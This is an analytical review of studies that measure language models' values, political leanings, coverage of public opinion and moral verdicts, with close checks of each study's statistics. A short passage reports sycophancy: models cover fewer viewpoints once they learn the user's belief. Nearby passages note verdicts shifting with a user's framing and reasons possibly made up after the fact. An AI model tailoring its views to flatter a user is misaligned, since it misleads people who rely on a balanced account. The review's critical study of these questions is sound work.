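| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement, novelty and challenge) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence), power (status and control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting or harming others), tradition (respect for customs) |
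| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself), universalism (tolerance and protection of all people and nature) |

The tenth value, hedonism (the pursuit of pleasure), belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz arranged the ten in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Someone who cares a lot about stimulation, for instance, usually cares less about security.

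### Early comparisons with countries

Tao's team asked five OpenAI models the ten map questions and compared their answers with those of 107 countries and territories. The models were released between 2020 and 2024. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to Sweden and GPT-4 Turbo to the Netherlands. All five leaned towards self-expression to a similar degree but differed more on the secular axis, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-3 and GPT-4.

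These distances also limit how close the models can be to each other. If two models are at distances a and b from the same point, the triangle inequality says that the distance d between them satisfies

|a − b| ≤ d ≤ a + b

GPT-3.5 Turbo was 5.14 from Jordan, so it was at least 1.04 from GPT-4o. The two models came from the same company, but they were at least a quarter as far apart as GPT-4o and Jordan.

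The study didn't strictly measure default answers, because every request began by telling the model that it was "an average human being", a "world citizen" or something similar. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would land near the world average, not near Finland. The results could therefore reflect errors in how the model represents the average person as well as its own leanings. GPT-4o's answers could also change greatly with the instructions. When the researchers told it that it had been born in Jordan and lived there, it came within 0.36 of the real Jordan. The same instruction for Finland increased its distance from the real Finland from 0.20 to 2.43.

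Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, compared eight models from five developers with six countries. They used a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which has many questions about work and scores cultures on six dimensions, such as how readily people accept unequal power. They had each model complete the survey 50 times, and measured distance by adding up the differences on the six dimensions.

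Five models were closest to the United States, including both DeepSeek models. DeepSeek V3.1 was 52 points away and GPT-5 was 87 points away, so they were at most 139 points apart, or an average of about 23 points per dimension. But Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large wasn't close to any of the six countries.

GPT-4's result seems to conflict with the earlier study, where the model was closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand, and the Islamic countries were among the furthest from it. This is partly because Luther and Brown's six countries didn't include any of those three. Most of the difference on each dimension in their results also came from one or two questions. A model's nearest country can change with the survey and the list of countries, so it doesn't reliably describe the model's values.

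### Twenty-five models on the map

In a broader comparison, The Economist's *AI models' values are very different from most people's* (June 2026) gave 25 frontier models the World Values Survey and placed them on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long excerpts from the article, reports that most models were in the secular, self-expressive corner, generally further into it than the Western countries there. Grok also scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly all countries. Condensed concepts' *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models*, another blog post about the article's charts, describes only a few models as close to the English-speaking countries.

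The same chart shows large gaps between models, which surprised the investor Tomasz Tunguz (*AI Worldviews*, 2026). He points out that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the secular axis. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were close together, and both were further towards self-expression than any other model. So a model's developer was a poor guide to its position. Models that are close together on this chart could still disagree on matters that the two axes don't measure.

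A model can land outside the range of countries on a value survey even if it always gives the majority answer, because a country's position is an average over people who disagree. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), whose title refers to Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, reports that GPT-3.5 chose "never justified" when asked whether it is justified for a man to beat his wife. The country with the most similar answers was New Zealand, where 91% of people chose the same option. GPT-3.5's answer was therefore more extreme than New Zealand's average, even though most New Zealanders agreed with it.

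This effect adds up over a whole survey. Suppose that in the most progressive country, 70% of people give the progressive answer to each of ten questions. The country would average 7 out of 10, while a model that always gives the majority answer would score 10. Most people there would agree with the model on any single question, but far fewer would agree with it on all ten. That share would be about 3% (0.7¹⁰) if people's answers were independent, and higher in practice because real answers tend to go together. Models that score outside the range of countries may therefore hold ordinary opinions, but more consistently than most people do.

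### American voters and divisive questions

The Economist also compared the models with American voters, using questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of the US electorate. It adapted a method by the political scientist Lee Drutman to score economic and social views separately. The newspaper concluded that, in American terms, the models are Democrats. According to the blog post, the chart shows that every model was much closer to people who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 than to those who voted for Donald Trump.

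This comparison with voters is useful evidence because most studies using the Political Compass had no human baseline. A badly placed center point could make models look left-wing on that test, but it couldn't make them resemble one group of voters more than another. But the voters answered in 2020, and public opinion may have changed since.

Grok was closer to the centre than the other models on economic issues but just as liberal on social ones. It can be socially liberal on this test and traditional on the world map because the map is based on questions about God, obedience and national pride, while this test covers American disputes such as affirmative action. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model and the only one that didn't favour affirmative action for women and minorities.

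The models differed more clearly on individual questions. Grok mostly agreed that people who become very rich usually deserve their success, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed. ChatGPT generally agreed that children should learn that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Grok rejected the idea, and Claude gave arguments for both sides without choosing a side. The models also split over whether Taiwan is a sovereign, independent country, which DeepSeek strongly denied. They all gave similar answers on same-sex marriage.

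The newspaper presumably picked some of these examples because the models disagreed on them, so we can't use them to estimate how often rivals disagree. But they do show that models with the same general leaning can, between them, take nearly every available position on a particular question.

The Economist's article also mentions Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie rated God as extremely important, answered that it was very proud to be a British citizen, and endorsed law and order more strongly than any of the frontier models. Some of the frontier models' secular lean therefore probably comes from modern text, which all their developers use.

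Models' answers also depend on the language of the questions. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. A user who switches from English to Chinese may therefore see a bigger change than one who switches to another company's model, and an English-only survey captures only part of the range of each model's answers.

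### A hundred models and ten values

The largest of these studies, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people from the latest wave of the World Values Survey. Each model answered roughly 150,000 queries because the researchers repeated the survey in 625 invented situations. These covered every combination of four kinds of pressure (economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and social rank) at five levels each.

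The survey doesn't measure Schwartz's ten values directly, so the researchers needed a way to convert the answers. Five AI models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled each question with the values it touched on, and the majority decided. The researchers then put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone says that friends are "very important", the answer is worth 1, while "rather important" is worth 0.66, "not very important" 0.33 and "not at all important" 0. A person's score on value k is the average over all the questions with that label:

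vₖ = Σ s_q / |Qₖ|

Here s_q is the person's score on question q, and Qₖ is the set of questions labelled with value k.

Some of the labels are odd. For example, all five AI models put the question about friends under both stimulation and conformity, although neither is an obvious match and the two are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. The ten scores are therefore only loosely related to the values they are named after. Four of the five models that did the labelling were also among those the study described in detail.

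Most models were further from their nearest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (a distance of 0.484). Many models also had low internal variance. Zhang and colleagues call this combination "value crystallization" and conclude that models have settled into a narrow, idealized set of values at the edge of the human range.

They also sorted the human respondents into five groups and matched each model to the nearest one. The smallest group, 10.5% of respondents, scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and the researchers named it the "Dynamic Challenger". Nine of the 12 models they list as closed-source were nearest to this group. The table gives a selection, including Doubao from ByteDance and Hunyuan from Tencent, two more Chinese companies.

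| Model | Distance from the human average | Highest-scoring values | Nearest human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | Hedonism, power, benevolence | Conventional Authority |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | Universalism, stimulation, self-direction | Conventional Authority |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity | Conventional Authority |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | Stimulation, achievement, conformity | Dynamic Challenger |
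| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 | Stimulation, self-direction, achievement | Dynamic Challenger |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism | Dynamic Challenger |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence | Conventional Authority |

The figure of nine in 12 looks less impressive because six of the nine models are OpenAI's. The six models from other companies split evenly, and the two Claude models fall into different groups even though they are from the same company and generation.

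The groups' names are also misleading when applied to models. The researchers describe the "Conventional Authority" group as valuing power highly and having almost no interest in stimulation, yet stimulation is Claude Opus 4.6's second-highest value and power isn't among Gemini's top three. A model well outside the human range is still nearest to some group, but it may not resemble that group much.

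### Is the core really narrow?

The low internal variance describes how much each model's own answers vary, so it doesn't support the claim. That variation also comes from changing the situation, while variation within a country comes from differences between people.

The researchers expected large, advanced models to have the most concentrated values, but the closed-source models had a higher average internal spread (0.159) than the open ones (0.110). The closed-source average seems to leave out Claude Opus 4.6, the most variable model in the table. Including it raises the average to 0.186.

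The distances in the table show that many of the models' average positions are not close together, as a narrow core would require. Hunyuan 7B is 0.410 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505, so by the triangle inequality they are at least 1.095 apart, more than twice the largest distance between any two countries.

The result extends beyond two unusual models. The full table has 22 models, which form 231 pairs. Based only on the models' distances from the human average, at least 40 of those pairs must be further apart than any two countries, and 24 of the 40 don't involve Gemini. The same is true of at least 13 of the 66 pairs among the 12 models listed as closed-source, so small open-weight models don't explain the result. These are minimum counts because two models at equal distances from the human average can lie in opposite directions from it.

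The comparison works only if both kinds of distance use the same scale. The 0.484 is a Wasserstein distance over the ten value scores. It includes differences in spread as well as in averages, so the countries' average positions are at most 0.484 apart. The researchers don't specify whether they calculated the table's distances from the ten scores or from the paper's two-dimensional plots. They almost certainly used the ten scores, because the plot distances for the same GPT models are about four to six times as large.

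A more serious doubt is whether the models' answers were converted into scores comparable with people's. Gemini's distance of 1.505 over ten values means a typical difference of 1.505/√10 = 0.48 on each. If people average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini would have to be close to one end on almost every value. That is possible, but the published formulas suggest another explanation. They define a person's score as an average over questions, but a model's as a sum in which some questions count negatively. Unless a further step put both on the same scale, the models' scores could be spread over a wider range than people's.

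Stretching would equally undermine the comparison between models and countries and the claim that models lie outside the human range, because both depend on the same scale. The study doesn't support a narrow core shared by all models, whether or not the scores are comparable. If they are, the models are far from people and also more scattered than countries. If they aren't, the study can't show how far models are from people.

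Another problem is that only the models were given the invented situations. The researchers found that pressure from social norms alone significantly changed the models' scores on eight of the ten values, so each model's average position partly reflects pressure that the human respondents didn't face. If most models react in the same way, the method makes them look further from people and more like each other than their default answers would.

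The impression of a tight cluster comes largely from the plots. The researchers made them with UMAP, a technique that reduces data with many dimensions to a two-dimensional picture. UMAP is designed mainly to keep close neighbours together, and it can stretch or shrink the gaps between groups. The researchers give distances from the human average for five GPT models, both on the ten value scores and in the plot. GPT-4o is the closest of the five on the scores but the furthest in the plot, while GPT-4o mini is the furthest on the scores but the second closest in the plot. Because of this distortion, the plots are weak evidence about how tightly rival companies' models cluster.

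The same table provides better evidence that the models lean in similar directions. Stimulation is among the three highest values for 11 of the 12 closed-source models, all except Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the three highest values for people overall are universalism, power and conformity. Several models may therefore differ from people in roughly the same direction but by widely varying amounts, which would resemble the pattern on The Economist's map.

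Models that lean in the same direction still differ on some values. In *the culture clash with AI bots*, from Smith School of Business, a researcher describes a February 2025 test in which Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek placed especially high importance on following rules, while other models put more weight on self-direction. The table partly matches this result, since the two Claude models are the only ones with conformity among their top three values. DeepSeek's top three include self-direction instead, so its result changed with either the model version or the test.

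## How much of the range of public opinion do the models cover together?

Even if most models lean the same way, someone who leans differently might find one company's model that suits them. Coverage is the share of human positions that at least one model, or some mixture of models, comes close to, so one unusual model can raise it a lot.

This example uses the same five invented models, which scored −5, −4, −4, −3 and +1, and assumes that people's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The table shows how many people score within one point of a model, or of a weighted average of models.

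| What has to be within one point | All five models | Without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A single model | 43% of people | 24% of people |
| A mixture of models | 62% of people | 24% of people |

An equal mixture of the models at −3 and +1 falls at −1, where there is no model. Mixing the other four with each other adds nothing, because they are so close together. No mixture can match someone at +5, because a weighted average can't lie beyond the most extreme model.

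### Whether people recognize their own views

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of coverage. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. The team recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each three questions from a set of 60. For each question, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on statements by other participants.

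The researchers grouped together people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented"):

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

Participants held six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that included only the view that laws should be stricter, held by 61%, and a mixed position, held by 5%, would have a coverage of 2/6, or 33%. Weighted by the number of people who hold each view, its coverage would be 66%.

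The eight models, from five developers, each covered 39% of viewpoints on average. Weighted by group size, their average coverage was 48%, less than the 52% an answer would get by covering only the largest group. Together, the models covered 69% of viewpoints, or 77% when weighted, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight covered it. Trying other companies' models would therefore help many people, but on a typical question 23% of participants belonged to groups that none of the eight answers represented well.

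If each model covered 39% of viewpoints independently of the others, the eight together would cover 1 − 0.61⁸, or 98%. They actually cover 69%, about as much as two or three independent models would. Similarity between the models probably explains much of the shortfall, but some groups may be hard to satisfy with any answer.

The pooled figure is also uncertain because only about 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them belonged to about three people. The average rating from such a small group can pass 4 by chance, and this is more likely to happen for at least one of eight models than for a single model. The 69% figure is therefore probably somewhat too high.

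It is also unclear what a good score would be. The researchers compared the models with a maximum of 100%, but a small group of people wouldn't reach that either. If 5% of the public holds a view, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that nobody in a random group of eight people holds it.

### Everyday requests in five countries

The 60 requests in Meta's Community Alignment study, by Zhang and colleagues, were much more ordinary. They included "Who were the Normans?" and a request for a funny toast at the wedding of a groom the user once dated. For each request, Llama 3.3 70B wrote answers reflecting different values, and the researchers selected two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced answer. About 70% of the requests concerned the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

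The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 requests, participants chose their favourite from the three selected answers and Llama's default answer. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented one 0. A person's position on each axis was the average of these scores.

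The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer people had seen. The models' English answers clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner. People's scores centred on the balanced position in all five countries and spread in every direction, well beyond that corner. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

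The team counted a person as covered if they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two axes. By this definition, the models cover 41% of people. The definition is generous, because someone can be above both minimums without being close to any model.

The scoring also treated people and models differently. A person who chose the balanced answer scored 0.5, but the judge gave a model 0.5 only for an exact tie, which was rare. A model whose answers were all slightly more secular than the balanced ones would therefore score 1, the same as a militantly secular model.

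### How much of the human spread could be chance

Each person saw about seven requests per axis, while each model answered about 21. A score based on so few choices is noisy. Suppose everyone had identical values and picked at random among answers worth 0, 0.5 and 1. A single pick has a variance of 1/6, so the standard deviation of people's averages over n picks would be

s = √(1 / 6n)

For seven picks, this is 0.15. But the researchers excluded every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. If that rate was similar on both axes, Americans had fewer than three scored picks per axis on average.

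| Scored picks per axis | Standard deviation from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 7 (nobody chooses the default answer) | 0.15 |
| 4.6 (India, 35% chose the default answer) | 0.19 |
| 2.7 (United States, 61% chose the default answer) | 0.25 |

A standard deviation of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, where the largest possible standard deviation is 0.5. Chance could explain about two-thirds of the variance in the Americans' scores if their total standard deviation was 0.3, and a little under 40% if it was 0.4.

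Chance could also produce a figure close to the headline 41%. Suppose the models' lowest scores were exactly at the balanced point on both axes. If people had no stable differences and picked at random, 35% of them would score at least that high on both axes with seven picks per axis, and 40% would with three. People surely do have some stable differences, but the 41% figure can't be used to measure how much of their diversity the models miss.

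The results by country are another reason for caution, because people's scores had similar distributions in all five countries, even though India and France are far apart on the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the requests were everyday and mostly non-political. It could also be because people often chose answers for their style or at random. Checking whether two halves of each person's choices gave similar scores would help to separate these explanations.

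The evidence for a shared lean is stronger, because random choices widen the spread of people's scores but don't explain why the models are off to one side. Still, leaving out the default answer makes the difference look larger. Most default answers were self-expressive, and when the researchers included them, people's scores shifted in that direction too, though they stayed balanced on the secular axis. If all four answers had been equally popular, people would have chosen the default 25% of the time. Americans chose it more than twice as often, so the kind of answer a model gives anyway was popular with them. (It may also have read more naturally than answers written to illustrate a value.)

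It also matters that people chose from a menu of answers, which always included both ends of the value dimension, while models wrote their own. Someone might choose a reply that draws on faith without ever having thought to write one, and a model might choose such a reply if it were offered. In a preliminary study, about 200 people per country wrote their own ideal answers to four requests, but the researchers used those answers to decide which value dimensions to study, not as a baseline for the models.

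### Asking for variety

Developers often train models on people's choices from small sets of answers, so it matters whether those sets contain real alternatives. Zhang and colleagues had each model answer the same request four times. On average, only 15% of these sets of four contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. This means 85% lacked a traditional answer and 70% lacked a survival-oriented one, although the paper's main text gives a range of 60% to 80%.

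Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably widen the range of values. Asking for "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply worked much better. The share of sets of responses with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose to 53%.

The researchers also compared this method with pooling rival models. They collected example answers in three ways, had a judge pick the most traditional or most survival-oriented ones, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on those choices. The table shows how often the judge found the trained model's answers closer to the target value than the original model's. A result of 50% means training had no effect.

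| Source of the example answers | Traditional | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | 49% | 51% |
| 21 models | 56% | 62% |
| One model, asked for diverse values | 81% | 81% |

Pooling the models helped a little, but much less than asking one model for variety. These 21 models came from an older dataset and aren't the 21 in the main study, so the result doesn't directly show how much pooling current rivals' models would help. The same judge chose the examples and scored the results, so the trained model learned what that judge classifies as a traditional answer. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found a similar benefit from asking for all the answers in one prompt, and found that which model gave the most varied answers depended on the question.

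Temperature made more difference in creative tasks. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) had five small open-weight models list uses for a rope, name unrelated words and write Harry Potter fan fiction. They measured coverage as the share of human responses that were close to a model response in embedding space. They also calculated how well a second, equally large group of human responses covered the first, which gives a human baseline that the other coverage studies lack.

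| Source of the responses | Uses for a rope | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, low temperature | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Models, high temperature | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Second human sample | 89% | 89% | 89% |

As the five models were pooled, each addition increased coverage by less. The full pool still covered less than the human sample, even though it contained more responses. The gap was largest for unusual human responses. These tasks didn't measure opinions, but if the same pattern holds for them, pooling several companies' models would help least in representing people with rare views.

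More variety isn't always an improvement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can seem more pluralistic by producing views that nobody holds. Yang and colleagues checked for a similar problem by measuring the share of model responses that resembled at least one human response. On the rope task, the higher temperature lowered this share from 97% to 92%. That was still slightly above the 90% for the second human sample, so the extra variety didn't come mainly from nonsense.

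### Mixtures of models

A person who agrees with no single model might still be close to a mixture of several. The data for testing this come from OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the whole public and with 60 demographic groups. For each question, they calculated

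score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities and people's answers, and N is the number of options. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall public than any model was. All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

The comparison with groups is harsher than it looks, because the score penalizes a model for giving uniform answers as well as for leaning to one side. If the public splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always answers yes scores 0.6, and so would any individual who answers yes. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, so its answers resembled one person's more than a group's.

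A high score doesn't show that a model shares a group's views either. Ada, the smaller of the two OpenAI models tested without post-training, had the highest score of the nine models for every ideological group, from very conservative to very liberal. It can hardly have matched all of their views, and probably scored well because it spread its probability over several options.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, used the same nine models to test mixtures. They took 50 people at random from each survey and looked for the weights that brought the models' combined answers closest to each person's, by minimizing

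error = Σ ‖Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ − u‖², with every wᵢ ≥ 0

Here Uᵢ is the list of probabilities that model i gives to the options, wᵢ is its weight, and u has a 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. The outer sum runs over the questions. The researchers set the weights using four-fifths of the questions and measured the error on the rest.

On the four surveys presented, the best mixture of models consistently had a lower error than the best single model, and adding models generally reduced the error. A mixture can do worse than the best single model on new questions, but not on the questions used to set the weights, because the mixture is allowed to give all the weight to one model.

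But hedging can lower squared error. Suppose two models always give opposite answers to yes-or-no questions, and a person agrees with each of them half the time. Either model alone has an error of 2 on half the questions and 0 on the others, for an average of 1. An equal mixture gives 50% to both options every time, so its error is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Mixing halves the error even though the mixture never favors either answer. A lower error is therefore weak evidence that the mixture shares the person's opinions. A better test would be to count how often the mixture's most likely answer matches the person's.

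The wider argument by Collina and colleagues is that competing models can serve people well even if none of them is well aligned with its users. They give the example of a doctor who consults several medical models, each biased towards the drugs of the company that sponsors it. Since the biases point in different directions, they can cancel out. A shared lean doesn't cancel. If every model has the same bias b, plus an independent error of its own with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of an average of k models is

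b² + s² / k

Adding models shrinks only the second term. A weighted average can do better than a plain one, but only if the models' views fall on both sides of the person's. The study's nine old models from two developers can't show whether the models on the market today meet that condition. The same team ran larger experiments on moral judgments and film ratings, in which mixtures of models cut the error by 52% to 75%. Each experiment used 100 artificial "models" made by giving language models differently worded instructions, so the results don't show what competition between companies adds.

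### Default answers and simulated people

The range of opinion in models' default answers differs from their ability to imitate people. Researchers who want cheap survey data give a model details about a person, such as age, race and party, and ask how that person would answer. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) tried this with GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, using questions on abortion and unauthorized immigrants from a large American election survey. The simulated groups contained far fewer minority opinions than the real groups.

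Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards accurate guesses. If a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and the model gives that answer with probability qᵢ, the chance of matching a random member is

Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ p₁

where p₁ is the share holding the most common opinion. The model reaches this maximum by always giving the majority's answer. In a group that splits 60–40, that strategy is right 60% of the time, while copying the 60–40 split is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The best way to guess one person's opinion therefore gives a poor picture of the group. The proof shows that the incentive would have this effect, but not that it is what caused the models' behaviour.

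Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer as members of 22 groups. Most of the models came somewhat closer to the groups' opinions, but they still matched some groups better than others. This test doesn't measure which opinions the models present by default. How well a model imitates conservatives, for example, doesn't determine whether it presents conservative arguments to users who haven't asked for them.

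Sycophancy may also narrow the range of views that a user sees. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' written answers with the claims people made in real online discussions. The answers covered fewer of those claims when the researchers revealed a user's belief to the models.

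## Do models reach the same verdicts on moral dilemmas?

On 500 short moral cases, three frontier models agreed with each other slightly more often than people did. On 2,939 real quarrels from Reddit, four somewhat older models agreed far less often. Both results are from 2026. The difference probably comes more from the cases and answer options than from the companies.

### Two results that seem to conflict

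The higher figure comes from Machidon and colleagues, who used cases from ETHICS, a public collection of moral questions for testing AI. They took 100 cases of each of five kinds: everyday wrongs, excuses for neglecting a duty, claims about what someone deserves, comparisons of two outcomes, and descriptions of character. Each case has two possible verdicts. In one case, a seller thinks he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three people who judged this case found his expectation reasonable, while all three frontier models found it unreasonable.

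The models' small lead in pairwise agreement (91.2% against 88.1%) comes from only a few cases. When three judges choose between two verdicts, either all three agree or one dissents, and then only one of the three pairs matches. If u is the share of unanimous cases, the average pairwise agreement is

A = u + (1 − u)/3

The models were unanimous on about 434 cases and the people on about 411. This difference of 23 cases is only slightly larger than chance could plausibly produce, so it is modest evidence that models agree with each other more than people do.

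The lower figure comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which used posts from "Am I the Asshole", a forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. In one post, a man is making tea when his girlfriend asks for an Earl Grey. Caffeine often gives her severe anxiety, so he asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. Three of the four models blamed nobody, and one blamed the girlfriend.

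| | ETHICS cases | Reddit conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5 72B |
| Length of a case | Usually a sentence or two | At least 1,000 characters |
| Possible verdicts | 2 | 5 |
| Agreement between models | 91% | 63% to 77%, average 71% |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.32 to 0.62 |
| Agreement between people | 88% | Not measured |

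Chance agreement explains little of the gap, since the kappas, which correct for it, are also far apart. The agreement and kappa figures imply chance agreement of roughly 40% to 46% on the Reddit posts and 52% on the ETHICS cases. The Reddit figure is above the 20% expected if the models had used the five options equally because 56% of the verdicts blamed the other party.

The number of possible verdicts matters more. One model might blame the other party while another blames nobody, but both clear the narrator. When the researchers altered the posts and a model changed its verdict, 42% of the changes did not affect whether it blamed the narrator. If the same share of disagreements between models is of this kind, merging the verdicts into two (narrator blamed or cleared) would raise average agreement from 71% to about 83%. This estimate is rough because the 42% is an average across models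 that differ widely (22% for Qwen and 72% for GPT-4.1).

The difficulty of the cases probably explains much of the rest. In a separate experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the reasoning that three models wrote out before answering. The models agreed on 82% of the cases in which they seldom rechecked their conclusions, but on only 25% of those in which they often did. Since the same models judged both groups of cases, the companies' training can't explain the drop.

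The effect of the models' age is harder to judge because nobody gave both sets of models the same cases. Qwen agreed least with the other three, which lowers the average. But newer models don't always agree either. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested a group of models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, on 100 dilemmas. The models' agreement with a human vote ranged from 62% to 88%. If both figures come from the same version of the dilemmas, the models with the lowest and highest agreement must have answered at least 26 of them differently.

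### Changing the story or changing the company

Some of the disagreement on the Reddit posts comes from inconsistency within each model rather than differences between companies. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96% of posts, and DeepSeek on 87%. Retelling a post in the third person changed a model's verdict 27% of the time, almost as often as two companies' models disagreed (29%). The retold version also replaced the forum's slang with neutral labels, so the switch to third person may not be the only cause.

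In the tea case, the researchers replaced the man's closing question with the claim that he had done nothing wrong. Three of the four models then switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Claude called him "paternalistic", Qwen called him judgmental, and DeepSeek wrote that he should have respected his girlfriend's autonomy. The same change in wording can therefore shift rival models' verdicts in the same direction. Across all the altered posts, average agreement between models rose by 0.6 percentage points.

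The 71% figure also describes models told to act as judges. On 100 posts chosen to balance the verdicts, the models blamed the narrator alone 38% of the time when they had to give a verdict first. When they received just the story, this share fell to 9%, and 21% of the replies contained no verdict. Most users just tell the story, so they would see more sympathy and practical advice than the forced verdicts suggest.

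### Shared reasons

The frontier models' reasons for condemning everyday wrongs overlapped far more than people's did, and their reasons in other kinds of cases also matched more closely. In the table, 1 means a perfect match. The last column covers all seven models in the ETHICS study, including four open-weight ones.

| Reasons compared | People with people | Frontier models with each other | People with models |
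|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind judgments of excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Main reason for judging an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Reason for judging what someone deserves | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

People and models can reject the same excuse for different reasons. In one example, someone says they don't need to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three people and all seven models rejected this excuse. Two of the people explained that the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while all the models chose "morally wrong" as their explanation. Across all the excuses, people's most common explanation was that the excuse was irrelevant (38%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. People also mentioned promise-keeping much more often than the models did.

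The frontier models therefore seem to share a moral vocabulary that differs somewhat from people's. The four open-weight models are an exception. Although all four derive from Gemma, they agreed with each other less than people agreed with each other on the main reason for judging an excuse (0.52) and on what someone deserves (0.57).

However, the reason a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' explanations changed along with their verdicts, and suspect that models often justify a verdict after the fact. If so, the shared reasons are better evidence of how models explain moral judgments than of how they make them.

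### Clear cases and contested ones

Researchers noticed early on that agreement between models depends on how clear a case is. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. In a clear scenario, a driver might have to choose between slowing down for a pedestrian and hitting them, while one of the ambiguous scenarios is about whether to help a terminally ill mother who is in constant pain and wants to die. They presented each scenario in six forms and collected several answers to each form.

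Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios, with some odd exceptions. At least seven of the 28 strongly preferred to cheat at cards by dealing from the bottom of the deck. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models had no firm preference, but GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 usually did. These four models had similar preferences, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four refused to assist the mother's suicide and would continue a revolution against an oppressive regime even though some people would be imprisoned or killed.

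The same four models had correlations of at most 0.28 with a second group, made up of open-weight models and two models from AI21 Labs. Scherrer and colleagues suspect the four were alike because they were trained on human preferences, whereas the open-weight models had learned only from academic tasks. The study didn't test this explanation, and the models in the two groups also differed in size and developer. It also didn't survey people on the ambiguous scenarios, so it couldn't show whether the four models agreed with each other more than people do.

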